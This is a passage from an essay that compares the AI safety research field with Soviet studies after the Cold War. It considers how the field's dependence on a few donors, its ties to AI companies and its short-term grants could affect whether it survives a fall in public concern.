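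The field's connection to AI companies makes it easier to discredit. Prospect complains that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate about risk, and that its warnings make its products sound powerful. Marcus thinks the warnings have already given the companies more power than they deserve. These complaints have had little effect while concern is high. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* predicts that people would dismiss talk of AI risk as sales talk after a crash, and even researchers who had never worked for an AI company would suffer.

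AI safety is also much younger. By 1991 Soviet studies had been acquiring professorships, libraries and language programmes for more than four decades. AI safety has mostly short grants, and its sense of urgency discourages people from building anything that takes longer. Skye Gunasekaran, who researches AI agents at a software company, told Marketplace that she was questioning her plan to get a PhD. Forgoing a PhD is reasonable if AI may transform the world within a few years, but if that doesn't happen, the field will have fewer people who can compete for university posts.

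### Whether it would fare worse or better

AI safety could do worse than Soviet studies because it depends on so few people. One couple provides over half of its private funding, and most of its workers could be gone within a few years of a serious cut. Soviet specialists with tenure kept teaching after public interest collapsed, and Title VI kept paying for centres partly because it covered the whole world. AI safety has no comparable federal programme. Its members could also find other work much more easily than a historian of Russia could, so they would be more likely to leave the field.

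Unlike the Soviet Union, AI would still exist after concern about it subsided. People who had lost interest in extinction would still use AI at work and object when it failed. The internet kept growing after the telecoms crash, and so did the need to secure it. AI safety can also draw researchers and professors from machine learning, which is far larger than any field adjacent to Soviet studies was. Even if most donors left, companies, governments and legal requirements would probably sustain more safety work than existed in 2022.

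The two cases may apply to different kinds of work. Security and routine testing seem likely to do better than Soviet studies did, but research on dangers from much more capable systems, which most donors meant to fund, could do considerably worse.

AI safety lost a large donor when the FTX cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022, yet the field almost tripled in size over the next three years. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as the collapse, however, and concern about AI rose sharply. The field's growth therefore doesn't show whether it could withstand the loss of a large donor while concern was falling.

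An AI company's first bad year would provide better evidence. If the company cut safety research on future models no more deeply than its other research, the commercial motive for that work would look stronger than it does now. If it kept only the safety staff who test its products, donors would know that they had to fund the other safety work themselves. Universities could provide evidence sooner. When the first holder of a professorship reserved by a donor for AI safety leaves, the department's choice of a successor would be much stronger evidence than the first appointment.
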